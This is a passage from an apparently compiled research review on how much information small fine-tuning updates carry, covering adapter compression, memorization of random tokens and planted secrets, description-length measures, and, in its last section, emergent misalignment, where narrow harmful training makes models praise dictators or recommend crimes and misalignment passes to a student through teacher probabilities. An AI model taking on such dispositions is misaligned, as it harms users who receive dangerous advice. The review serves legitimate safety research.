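An adapter that still works at 30% strength, with a γ of 0.6, should need about 0.5 bits per number. On 42 adapters not used to choose the rule, the typical error was 0.07 bits per number, though David and colleagues had already measured those adapters' rates when they formulated it. The rule suggests that *R*\* mostly reflects how much stronger the adapter is than it needs to be. Longer training on the same examples presumably adds excess strength, so the adapter can lose more before the behavior degrades.

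### The same data on different base models

The behavioral rate of a dataset also changes with the base model. David and colleagues compared three datasets on seven models. One dataset is for XBRL tagging, which attaches standard labels to the figures in company accounts. It had the lowest rate on six of the models, but on Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics dataset had a lower rate.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B have the same architecture, so their adapters have the same number of parameters. Keeping 90% of the gain from mathematics data took 0.41 bits per parameter (about 17 million bits in total) on the general model and 1.03 (about 42 million) on the model with extra mathematics training. The mathematics model needed more bits, contrary to what one would expect, possibly because the measure covers only the improvement from fine-tuning. A model that is already good at mathematics has less to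 gain, and the remaining gain may consist of finer corrections that rounding destroys more easily.

David and colleagues tried to predict the rate before training, using a statistic based on the gradients that the data produce in the base model. It ranked datasets well on Mistral-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and less well on Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.59. In three later tests, two of them on new base models, the correlations were between −0.4 and 0.1. The best predictor across models was how repetitive the training text is, as measured by an ordinary file compressor. Repetitiveness can't fully explain the rate, because it is the same for every model, while the order of the datasets changes between models.

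Donoway and colleagues describe this dependence as the difference between eliciting an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the same idea to look for hidden behaviors. The method trains a random fraction of a model's weights on a behavior for 100 steps and divides the result by the result of training all the weights. It then compares the model with similar ones thought not to have the behavior. A model that learns the behavior unusually well with few weights may already have had it.

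### Repairing a corrupted adapter

Compression can also improve an adapter. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 mathematics problems, each with its correct answer but the worked explanation of a different problem. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% for the base model to 23.7%. When they removed half of the adapter's directions and rounded the rest to 1 bit per number, accuracy rose to 82.9%. An adapter trained on the uncorrupted data scored 83.2%.

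About 54 of the 59 recovered points only bring the model back to where it was before fine-tuning. Deleting the adapter would have done as much. The surprising part is the remaining 5 points, which mean that something useful survived in an adapter that had ruined the model. David and colleagues ran several controls, averaged over three training runs:

| What remains of the corrupted adapter | GSM8K accuracy |
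|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 77.6 |
| Everything | 23.8 |
| Every direction, 1 bit | 65.1 |
| Everything but the strongest direction, 16 bits | 30.9 |
| Strongest direction, 16 bits | 42.8 |
| Strongest direction, 1 bit | 83.2 |
| One random direction, 16 bits | 80.1 |

The update's strongest direction is harmful at full precision but helpful after rounding to 1 bit, so selecting a good direction can't explain the repair. Rounding also weakens the update. When David and colleagues kept that direction at full precision and reduced its strength, they recovered most of the accuracy, though rounding still did slightly better.

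They explain the effect of strength with a quadratic approximation. If the model runs with a fraction α of the update, its accuracy is roughly

$$U(\alpha) \approx U(0) + g\alpha - \tfrac12 h\alpha^2$$

Strengthening the update helps at first, at a rate *g*, but the curvature *h* eventually outweighs the benefit. The best strength is *g*/*h*, and any strength below twice that beats the base model. A parabola that starts at 77.6, rises to 82.9 and ends at 23.7 peaks at 23% of full strength. This is only an illustration, since real accuracy need not follow a parabola. Not every way of weakening the update works. Scaling the whole update down to the size of its strongest direction left accuracy at 23.9%.

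David and colleagues trained corrupted adapters at several ranks and compressed all of them to a single direction at 1 bit. Those trained at rank 1 reached about 60%, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached 78 to 81%, so the final size doesn't explain the repair either. Training at a rank above 1 seems to make the useful part easier to recover.

Model size made a large difference. These are GSM8K accuracies for the Qwen2.5 family, with the corrupted adapter again compressed to one direction at 1 bit:

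| Weights | Base | Corrupted | Compressed | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.0 | 9.4 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 51.6 | 13.6 | 59.0 | 67.6 |
| 3 billion | 60.4 | 17.4 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| 7 billion | 75.6 | 22.8 | 80.8 | 81.0 |

Compression recovered 9% of the improvement from clean data in the smallest model and 96% in the largest. Questions with correct answers may be enough to produce the largest model's improvement, which was only 5 points, while the smallest model's 22-point improvement apparently required the explanations.

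David and colleagues also report that the repaired adapter does less harm outside its training task. On harder mathematics, it kept 97% of the base model's accuracy, while the clean adapter kept only 44%. The answer format probably exaggerates this difference. On multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, the clean adapter's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 1.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test allowed only 32 tokens per answer, so a model trained to write out its working would run out before naming a letter. On MATH-500, which allowed 1,024 tokens, the clean adapter scored 49.5%, the repaired one 59.0% and the base model 58.5%.

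The directions that do the most harm vary from case to case. In these adapters the strongest directions did most of the harm, the middle ones helped, and the weakest had little effect. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found the reverse in fully fine-tuned classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as treating a comment as toxic because it mentions a particular group. Keeping only the strongest 5 to 20% of the directions narrowed the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by 23 to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The two findings may be compatible, because the wrong explanations were in every training example and would have strongly affected the update, while a shortcut is a weaker pattern that holds only some of the time. David and colleagues corrupted their data on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary mistakes in training data behave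 the same way.

### Comparing the three counts

The three studies count different things:

| | Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | David and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must survive | A chosen test score | No fixed share; 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy did | 90% of the reduction in loss |
| What counts | Script, plus any data or weights | Rounded numbers and their five values | Compressed adapter file |
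| What is free | Base model, Python and its libraries | Base model, decoder, random matrices | Base model, decoder |
| How they kept it small | Tried prompts, data and adapters | Trained few numbers from a larger teacher | Compressed a finished adapter |
| Typical size in bits | 4,000 to 25 million | 3,426 to 7,987 | Millions to tens of millions |

The 3,426 bits for reinforcement learning on programming problems and the 3,992 bits for a translation prompt can't be compared directly, because only the second figure includes a Python script. Adding even the minimal script that runs a base model would nearly double the first figure, and removing that script from the second would leave about 1,000 bits. The studies also used different base models, and the same dataset can have very different rates on different models.

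The sizes in the third column run to millions of bits mostly because the adapters were large before compression. A rank-16 adapter has 10,000 times as many numbers as the TinyLoRA student, and keeping only its strongest direction at 1-bit precision still leaves a file of 0.40 megabytes, or 3.2 million bits. Nobody trained these adapters to be small, so their size gives little indication of how small an update with the same effect could be.

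The number of bits needed can depend more on what the receiver already has than on any of the factors above. *From LoRA to Language* (2026), which describes a method for turning an adapter into a written description of its skill, notes that naming one of its 11,000 training skills takes about 13.4 bits. A receiver who already had all 11,000 adapters would need only those bits to identify the right one.

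A compressed update plus a decoding script is a program, so the second and third kinds of measurement also give upper bounds on program length for the same model, task and score. Program length doesn't give an upper bound on the size of an update, because the shortest program may use a prompt and change no weights. This makes it the most general of the three measures and the least tied to fine-tuning.

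## 2026: how much of its training data an update stores

An ordinary update contains information that the shortest program for the same skill would leave out, including details of individual training examples. These details matter for privacy because people publish adapters trained on private data, such as clinical notes or customer conversations. Experimenters can also use them to get a lower bound on the information in an update, which compression can't provide, by putting a known amount of information into the training data and recovering it from the model.

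### Filling a model with random tokens

Ordinary text is unsuitable for this, because a model can get better at predicting a training sentence either by storing it or by learning more about the language. Morris (2025) and seven co-authors avoided the problem by training on random tokens, in work later published as *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris also led the TinyLoRA study.) Tan, Du and Feng applied the method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*

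Each of their training sequences has 64 tokens, drawn independently from a list of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Knowing the language or the other sequences doesn't help to predict it. If the trained model encodes sequence *x* in ℓ(*x*) bits, the number of memorised bits is

$$m(x) = \max(0,\; 704 - \ell(x))$$

A sequence the model encodes in 104 bits therefore counts as 600 memorised bits. Sequences the model had never seen scored below 0.25 bits on average, so the model encodes training sequences in fewer bits because it has stored information about them.

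The capacity is the total number of bits memorised across the whole training set, once training on larger sets no longer increases that total. One adapter with 197,000 trainable parameters stored 620,000 bits from a training set containing 1.4 million, and 653,000 bits from one containing 5.8 million.

*How much can language models memorize?* gives a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for whole GPT-style models. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. On ordinary text, models memorised examples until they reached capacity. After that, the amount they had memorised about individual examples fell as they began to generalise.

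The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach and found about 0.78 bits per parameter in transformers only 10 to 22 numbers wide, which had to learn one random answer per example.

### What an adapter can hold

Tan and colleagues did their longest runs on a language model with 2.2 million weights, pretrained on Wikipedia text. The capacities, in bits per trainable parameter, were:

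| What training could change | Trainable numbers | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| 190 input vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

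A rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much information per parameter as full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on the larger Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion weights) stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter.

The three adapters with about 37,000 numbers show that placement matters as well as size. Thinking Machines had already found that adapters on attention matrices learn less than those on MLP matrices. The same difference appears here with meaningless data, so it can't depend on anything specific to language. It probably arises because an MLP adapter directly changes what the network computes at each position, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was more than fourfold, though attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate.

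Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the number of parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23, so the larger adapter stored more bits per parameter. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that capacity is finite and grows with rank, but reports that lower ranks can store more per parameter. It measured recalled knowledge, though, rather than bits. It also compared ranks on a fixed amount of data, which makes a large adapter look inefficient if the data doesn't fill it.

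The theoretical study *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar order of magnitude, measured in associations rather than bits. Simulated models that learned stories of 600 tokens reached about 80% of a limit of one association for every two trainable parameters, or 2.5 parameters per association. At 3.40 bits per parameter, the rank-16 adapter needs 3.2 parameters for each 11-bit random token.

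These capacities take a lot of training to reach. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter held only about 1.1 bits per parameter after 40 passes through 3,200 random sequences, and 2.2 after 320 passes. The rank-64 adapter of Biderman and colleagues made only four passes through its data, which may have left most of its capacity unused. That may explain why it fell behind full fine-tuning on code questions, although it seemed to have more than enough capacity for them.

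### Storage on a random network

An adapter acts through a frozen network, so one might expect a pretrained network to make storage easier. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to three frozen networks of identical shape. One had learned from Wikipedia text, one from artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and one had random weights. They then repeated the runs with one extra trainable number that multiplies the network's output scores. The bits per parameter were:

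| Frozen network | Fixed output scale | Trainable output scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Artificial sequences | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Random weights | 0.71 | 3.23 |

With a fixed scale, the random network looks like a bad place to store anything. The reason is in the last step of the computation, where the network exponentiates the score of each token and divides by the total to get probabilities. In the random network the highest possible score was about 3.8, and the other 2,047 scores stayed near zero. The largest probability it could give any token was therefore

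$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8}+2047} \approx 0.02$$

Encoding a token with that probability takes about 5.5 bits, so the adapter could save at most half of the 11 bits, however well it had learned the sequence. The pretrained networks allowed scores of 18 and 27, high enough for near certainty. Once training could adjust the scale, the random network stored more than either pretrained network.

An older experiment seems to contradict this. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), GPT-2 memorised random strings of bytes with 1,000 trainable numbers in a random subspace, while a randomly initialised network could not do so efficiently. A fixed output scale may have been the obstacle in that experiment too, but the training method was also different.

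If the newer result holds, an adapter's capacity to store arbitrary data comes almost entirely from its own parameters. The effect of a small update on a skill, however, depends heavily on the base model. Training four numbers raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models by several points but did not improve those of Llama or Mistral.

### Why these capacities are lower bounds

The readings were still rising when training stopped, by 2 to 7% over the last doubling of steps on the small model. An update trained with a different optimiser might also store more.

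The formula also misses partial learning. A pretrained model has learned to predict text, so it gives random tokens lower probabilities than a uniform guess would. Qwen2.5-0.5B starts at 1,068 bits per sequence, compared with 704 for a uniform guess, and the formula counts no storage for a sequence until the adapter has removed those 364 extra bits. When Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on 6,400 sequences, it learned the overall statistics of random tokens and cut the codelength of unseen sequences to about 840 bits. No training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the measured storage was zero.

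Even at 2 bits per parameter, a lower bound, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. David and colleagues used about 17 million bits to keep 90% of the gain from mathematics training in an adapter of that size, which leaves plenty of room for other content.

### What supervised and reinforcement learning store

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter stores during ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't designed to fill it. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO, making three passes over 2,000 prompts each time. The first task was three-digit addition, which the model already got right 77% of the time.

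They compared how many bits the adapter saved on its training answers with how many it saved on 2,000 unseen answers. Learning to add helps with both sets, so the difference should come from storing the examples. One set might happen to be easier, so they also trained control adapters on other additions and subtracted the difference those showed:

| | Accuracy | Extra bits saved on training answers | Same for controls | Specific to the examples |
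|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.5–96.0% | 215 | 22 | about 193 |
| GRPO | 94.0% | 113 | 55 | about 57 |

At about the same accuracy, SFT stored roughly three times as much about its examples as GRPO did. The ratio is imprecise, because each figure is an average of three runs and the SFT controls varied by 36 bits (one standard deviation). SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which may account for part of the difference. Both amounts are tiny, which is unsurprising because a model that can add has little to gain from memorising sums. SFT's 193 bits are about a tenth of a bit per example, in an adapter that could hold perhaps 4 million bits.

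GRPO stored some information even though each score carries at most one bit, because training makes every token of a rewarded answer more probable. The model often produced the correct answer in this task, so training reinforced it many times.

The second task shows what happens with answers the model rarely produces. The model had to read a field from a fictional personnel record in the prompt, which requires no storage at all. Among the records, the experimenters planted secrets, such as a question about a user's code, whose answers appeared only as training targets. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on ordinary records, but the bits they stored about the secrets were very different:

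| Secret | Information | Times planted | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 6.6 bits | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two digits | 6.6 bits | 16 or 64 | Nearly all | 0 |
| Eight digits | 26.4 bits | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 26.4 bits | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 26.4 bits | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

Overall, SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones. Planting an eight-digit number once was enough to store a sixth of its bits, because the adapter saw it three times.

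GRPO can teach the model a secret only if the model happens to guess it. The model never guessed an eight-digit number. For each two-digit secret planted 64 times, it produced 1,536 answers, and between 0 and 10 of them were right. The average codelength of these secrets fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, and it would have to fall below 6.6 bits for the formula to give a stored amount above zero. The model did learn a little, because the codelength fell by 0.48 bits for the secret with ten correct guesses, compared with 0.10 bits for those with none. Longer training could therefore lead the model to store short secrets, and Tan and colleagues say that other reward designs might too.

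### Counting bits during training

Random tokens and planted secrets work because the experimenter knows in advance how much information they contain. For ordinary training data, researchers can estimate the amount from the loss during training, using prequential (predictive sequential) coding. The protocol between Alice and Bob described earlier is an example. In practice, researchers encode a whole batch of answers before training on it. Only the first pass over the data adds to the code length, because Bob already has the answers in later passes.

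Suppose there are four batches of 100 answers:

| Batch | Model that encodes it | Bits per answer | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | 8 | 800 |
| 2 | After batch 1 | 5 | 500 |
| 3 | After batches 1 and 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 4 | After batches 1 to 3 | 3.5 | 350 |

Alice sends 2,050 bits in total. After several more passes, suppose the finished model needs 3 bits for a new answer and 1 bit for an answer from its training set. One can subtract either figure:

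$$\text{EDL} = 2050 - 400\times 3 = 850 \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = 2050 - 400\times 1 = 1650$$

The first result is the excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues, which counts only what helps with new answers. The second is the prequential regret, which also counts what the model has learned about these 400 answers alone. The 800-bit difference is therefore example-specific storage. If the training answers and the new ones are equally hard for the base model, this is the same quantity that Tan and colleagues measured for addition.

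In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a similar area, between the loss curve and the final loss, to estimate how much structure a model extracts from data. They treat it as a simple heuristic and prefer a more rigorous measure that compares a teacher model with a student.

### What excess description length leaves out

EDL can be small even when the model has stored a lot. Donoway and colleagues consider a task made up of *K* separate concepts, where seeing one example of a concept saves Δ bits on every later answer about it. After *n* random examples, the expected value is approximately

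$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, ten examples teach the model nearly ten concepts, or about 48 bits, but EDL is only 2.3 bits because most new answers concern the other 90 concepts. After 500 examples, EDL is 480 bits, close to the maximum of 500. In the extreme case, a planted secret that no test question covers adds nothing to EDL, even if the model has stored it completely.

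The answer format can also distort the measure. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", and this can dominate the early part of the curve before the model has learned any of the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer itself.

They also argue that one yes-or-no answer can supply many bits if it eliminates all but one of the possible rules. A rare answer can do this, but yes-or-no answers, like pass-or-fail rewards, supply at most one bit on average, although the paper suggests that they can average more.

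Dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters gives a rough test of whether an adapter has run out of storage capacity. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicits an ability the model already has, and at 1 bit or more when it teaches a new one. Teaching a necessary skill beforehand, such as multiplication, lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. The threshold for new abilities is not far below the capacities measured with random tokens. The threshold for existing abilities is at least 20 times lower than those capacities, so something other than storage must limit adapters that fall behind there.

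So far, EDL is defined only for supervised fine-tuning. It therefore can't yet show how much of the change from reinforcement learning generalises.

### Which rule the training data can pay for

Prequential coding can also estimate how many bits it takes to describe a particular rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to predict which of several rules a network will learn. They assume that the network learns the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the labels using it.

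Suppose a misleading shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per label, while the correct rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 2,000 examples, and the correct rule does after that. More data isn't always better, because with enough of it a still more complicated rule can give the shortest total, even if it relies on quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. On images of coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the correct rule, networks switched between rules in the predicted order as the training set grew.

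### Regret as a bound on the size of the update

Every bit that Alice sends encodes an answer, yet Bob ends up with the trained weights. A description of the weights must therefore be contained in the 2,050 bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved in October that, under one condition, the regret is large enough to cover it. For training without randomness, their theorem gives

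$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \ge H(\theta \mid X)$$

Here θ stands for the trained weights and *X* for the questions. The right side is the average number of bits needed to specify the weights to a receiver who has the questions and knows the probability of each possible training outcome. Nobody can compute those probabilities for a real network, so nobody can use them to compress the weights to this size.

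The theorem's condition is that an ideal decoder, given the weights and the whole training procedure, can't recover the training answers with fewer bits than the finished model needs to encode them. In the example, the finished model needs 400 bits. The decoder might need fewer, because even a tiny change in a weight could reveal something about the answers. If it needed only 50 bits, the weights could contain up to 2,050 − 50 = 2,000 bits of information about the answers, and the regret of 1,650 bits would be too low.

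Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails when a model fits its training data badly or memorises it strongly, and that they can't check it directly. It may fail more often than that, because at ordinary numerical precision, changing one training answer usually changes at least some weights, so the weights may identify the answers almost exactly. The full prequential codelength, 2,050 bits in the example, is a safer bound. On average it is always enough to describe the weights, because Bob can rebuild them from those bits. The two bounds are close when the finished model predicts its training labels almost perfectly, but they can be far apart for language models, which usually remain uncertain about the exact wording of an answer.

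The experiments tested a consequence of the theorem rather than the theorem itself. In 540 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training loss. Part of this correlation is automatic, because regret equals EDL plus the number of examples times that gap. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, three of the 99 networks had barely learned the task and had negative regret, which can't bound the size of anything. Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they name language models as future work.

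## 2025 to 2026: changes of disposition made by very small updates

Most of the small updates described so far improved a skill, which a test score can measure. A disposition is harder to measure because it has to appear on inputs unlike the training data. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When they trained on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of this misbehavior disappeared, so the code alone can't be the cause.

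The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. Most later studies score answers the same way. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish from a damaged model.

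### Rank 1 against higher ranks

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with plainly harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect and that models with only half a billion weights were susceptible. A rank-1 adapter on the output matrix of one MLP block in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model has about 19,000 numbers, or about 300,000 bits at 16 bits each.

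In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training on risky financial advice sharply raised the share of misaligned answers, both with one rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the network.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured how the rate changes with rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code and sampled 800 answers at each rank. The results, in per cent, were:

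| Rank | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 21 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 14 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 7 | 1.4 |

The smallest update caused the most misalignment and the most general damage. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3% misaligned answers, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the rate after training on secure code.

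Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter can't easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency that the model already has and that also makes insecure code more likely. In their account, a larger update has room to learn the skill separately. The low-rank adapter may have too few directions in which to change each matrix. It is very unlikely to lack storage. If the rank-1 adapters covered every layer, as the rank-32 ones did, they had about 8 million numbers, which could store about 17 million bits at the 2 bits per number measured with random tokens.

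Drake and Eberstadt's evidence for an effect of rank itself is limited. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so they interpret the table as showing how far each adapter had trained, not the effect of rank alone. Each rank in the table had a single run, and when they repeated the rank-32 run with four other random seeds, one of the four showed no effect. The 14B and 7B models gave no more than about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general either, since it led to about 20% misaligned answers when the model was trained on bad medical advice.

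### When the effect appears

In other experiments, reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on risky financial advice and found that misalignment generally rose as training loss fell. The type of data may explain the difference. Harmful advice is already close to general harmfulness, so a model that learns it better becomes more harmful, but a model with enough freedom can learn to write insecure code without becoming harmful in general.

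Insecure code also doesn't trigger the effect reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on it with rank-32 adapters and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They used 240 unfinished sentences as prompts and two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which have 671 and 235 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, and seven never did. They also cite an experiment in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data. The rank-1 findings in smaller models came from training on harmful advice, so these results don't contradict them.

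Misalignment appeared late in the training runs. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at that point kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. This order suggests that the models could learn most of the task without becoming misaligned, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe.

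Misalignment spreads unevenly even when the training data are plainly harmful. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained a model on bad answers from one dataset and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks, so a model trained on bad medical advice was typically more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Some requests, such as summarizing a mathematical passage, are hard to answer in a way that is both coherent and harmful. Most other studies use open-ended questions, which are much easier to answer that way, so their results may make the disposition look broader than it is.

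Askin and colleagues also varied how a deliberately misaligned teacher model trained a student model on harmless prompts. In one condition, the student wrote all the answers, and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for the student's words. The student still became misaligned, and more so than after supervised training on the teacher's answers. Filtering the training text can't prevent this, because the student's text contains no harmful material.

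### How long the change lasts

Rao and colleagues tested whether a change of disposition lasts by training a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to be enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again, so its apparent resistance came from the difference in length.

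Rao and colleagues also checked whether the adapter's direction turned abruptly when misalignment set in, as Turner and colleagues had reported. They saw one such turn, about 200 steps into training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior. In later phases, the direction swung irregularly whether the model was getting better or worse. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggests.

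Nadaf replies that the length mismatch was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues had generated, not in the original harmful data. Correcting it removed the immunity but not the misalignment. Nadaf adds that the comparison of adapter directions is only correlational and has no random baseline. The reply is fair about the basic effect, since the rank-1 adapter did misalign the model in the new experiments. However, one of Nadaf's own results raises a more serious doubt about the original experiment, because the contrast that originally defined the phenomenon was absent or even reversed. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the same code presented as teaching material led to 4.5 to 8.0%.

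The change is also easy to undo with ordinary training. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any of their 12 datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever dataset had caused it.

### A direction shared by different updates

If different harmful datasets strengthen the same existing tendency, they should change the model's internal state in similar ways. For each token, this state is a list of numbers (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B) that each layer takes as input and adds to. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a companion study to Turner's, Soligo and colleagues extracted such a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune. Drake and Eberstadt describe how they used it to steer the original model and removed it from that fine-tune and two others.

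Nadaf compared three published adapters, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Their changes to the model's internal state had a similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.11 for random adapters. To see whether the pattern existed before fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through the original model, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference between the resulting states gave a small set of directions for each subject. The sets for four subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

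Nadaf then intervened on these directions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| None, after harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% | – |
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the untouched model, at increasing strength | 0.3 to 45.4% | None |

This is good evidence that a tendency present before fine-tuning can produce the behavior, but weaker evidence about how fine-tuning normally produces it. Removing the directions also eliminated the bad advice the model was being trained to give, so the model may have lost the ability to play any bad character. Removing them only after training cut misalignment by about a third.

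Pushing a model's internal state away from a harmful direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model and from 19% to 28% in a 32B one. Nadaf reports their explanation that training compensates for the constant push, and adds that pushing against a direction is a different operation from removing it.

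A simple direction in the internal state also doesn't identify a small harmful part of the weight update. The part of each published update that lay along Nadaf's directions made up only 0.3% of the update's size, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did reduce misalignment, by deleting a sparse set of weights before fine-tuning. When the weights were identified from one harmful subject, deleting them also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

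### Why a rank-1 update acts like an added vector

The arithmetic of a rank-1 update explains why one adapter can have such a uniform effect. Write the update as a column *b* times a row *a*ᵀ. For an input *x*, the adapted matrix gives

$$(W + \gamma\, b a^{\top})x = Wx + \gamma\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The input determines only how much of the vector *b* the adapter adds. Suppose γ is 1 and *a* is (1, 0, −1). The input (3, 5, 1) gives *a*·*x* = 2, so the adapter adds 2*b*. The input (1, 4, 1) gives zero, so the adapter adds nothing. If *a*·*x* is about the same for every token, the update amounts to adding a constant vector. Otherwise, *a* acts as a gate. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA in this way and treats an adapter of higher rank as a sum of several gated vectors.

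An adapter that can use many directions may use only one. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to choose risky options and tested whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking. They recorded the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line.

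They then trained a single constant vector in place of the adapter. The vector did as well as the adapter or better on every task that didn't involve a trigger. For tasks in which the model had to work out what a made-up function did, training with different random seeds produced quite different vectors. Different directions can therefore produce similar behavior, although Nadaf's three adapters did converge.

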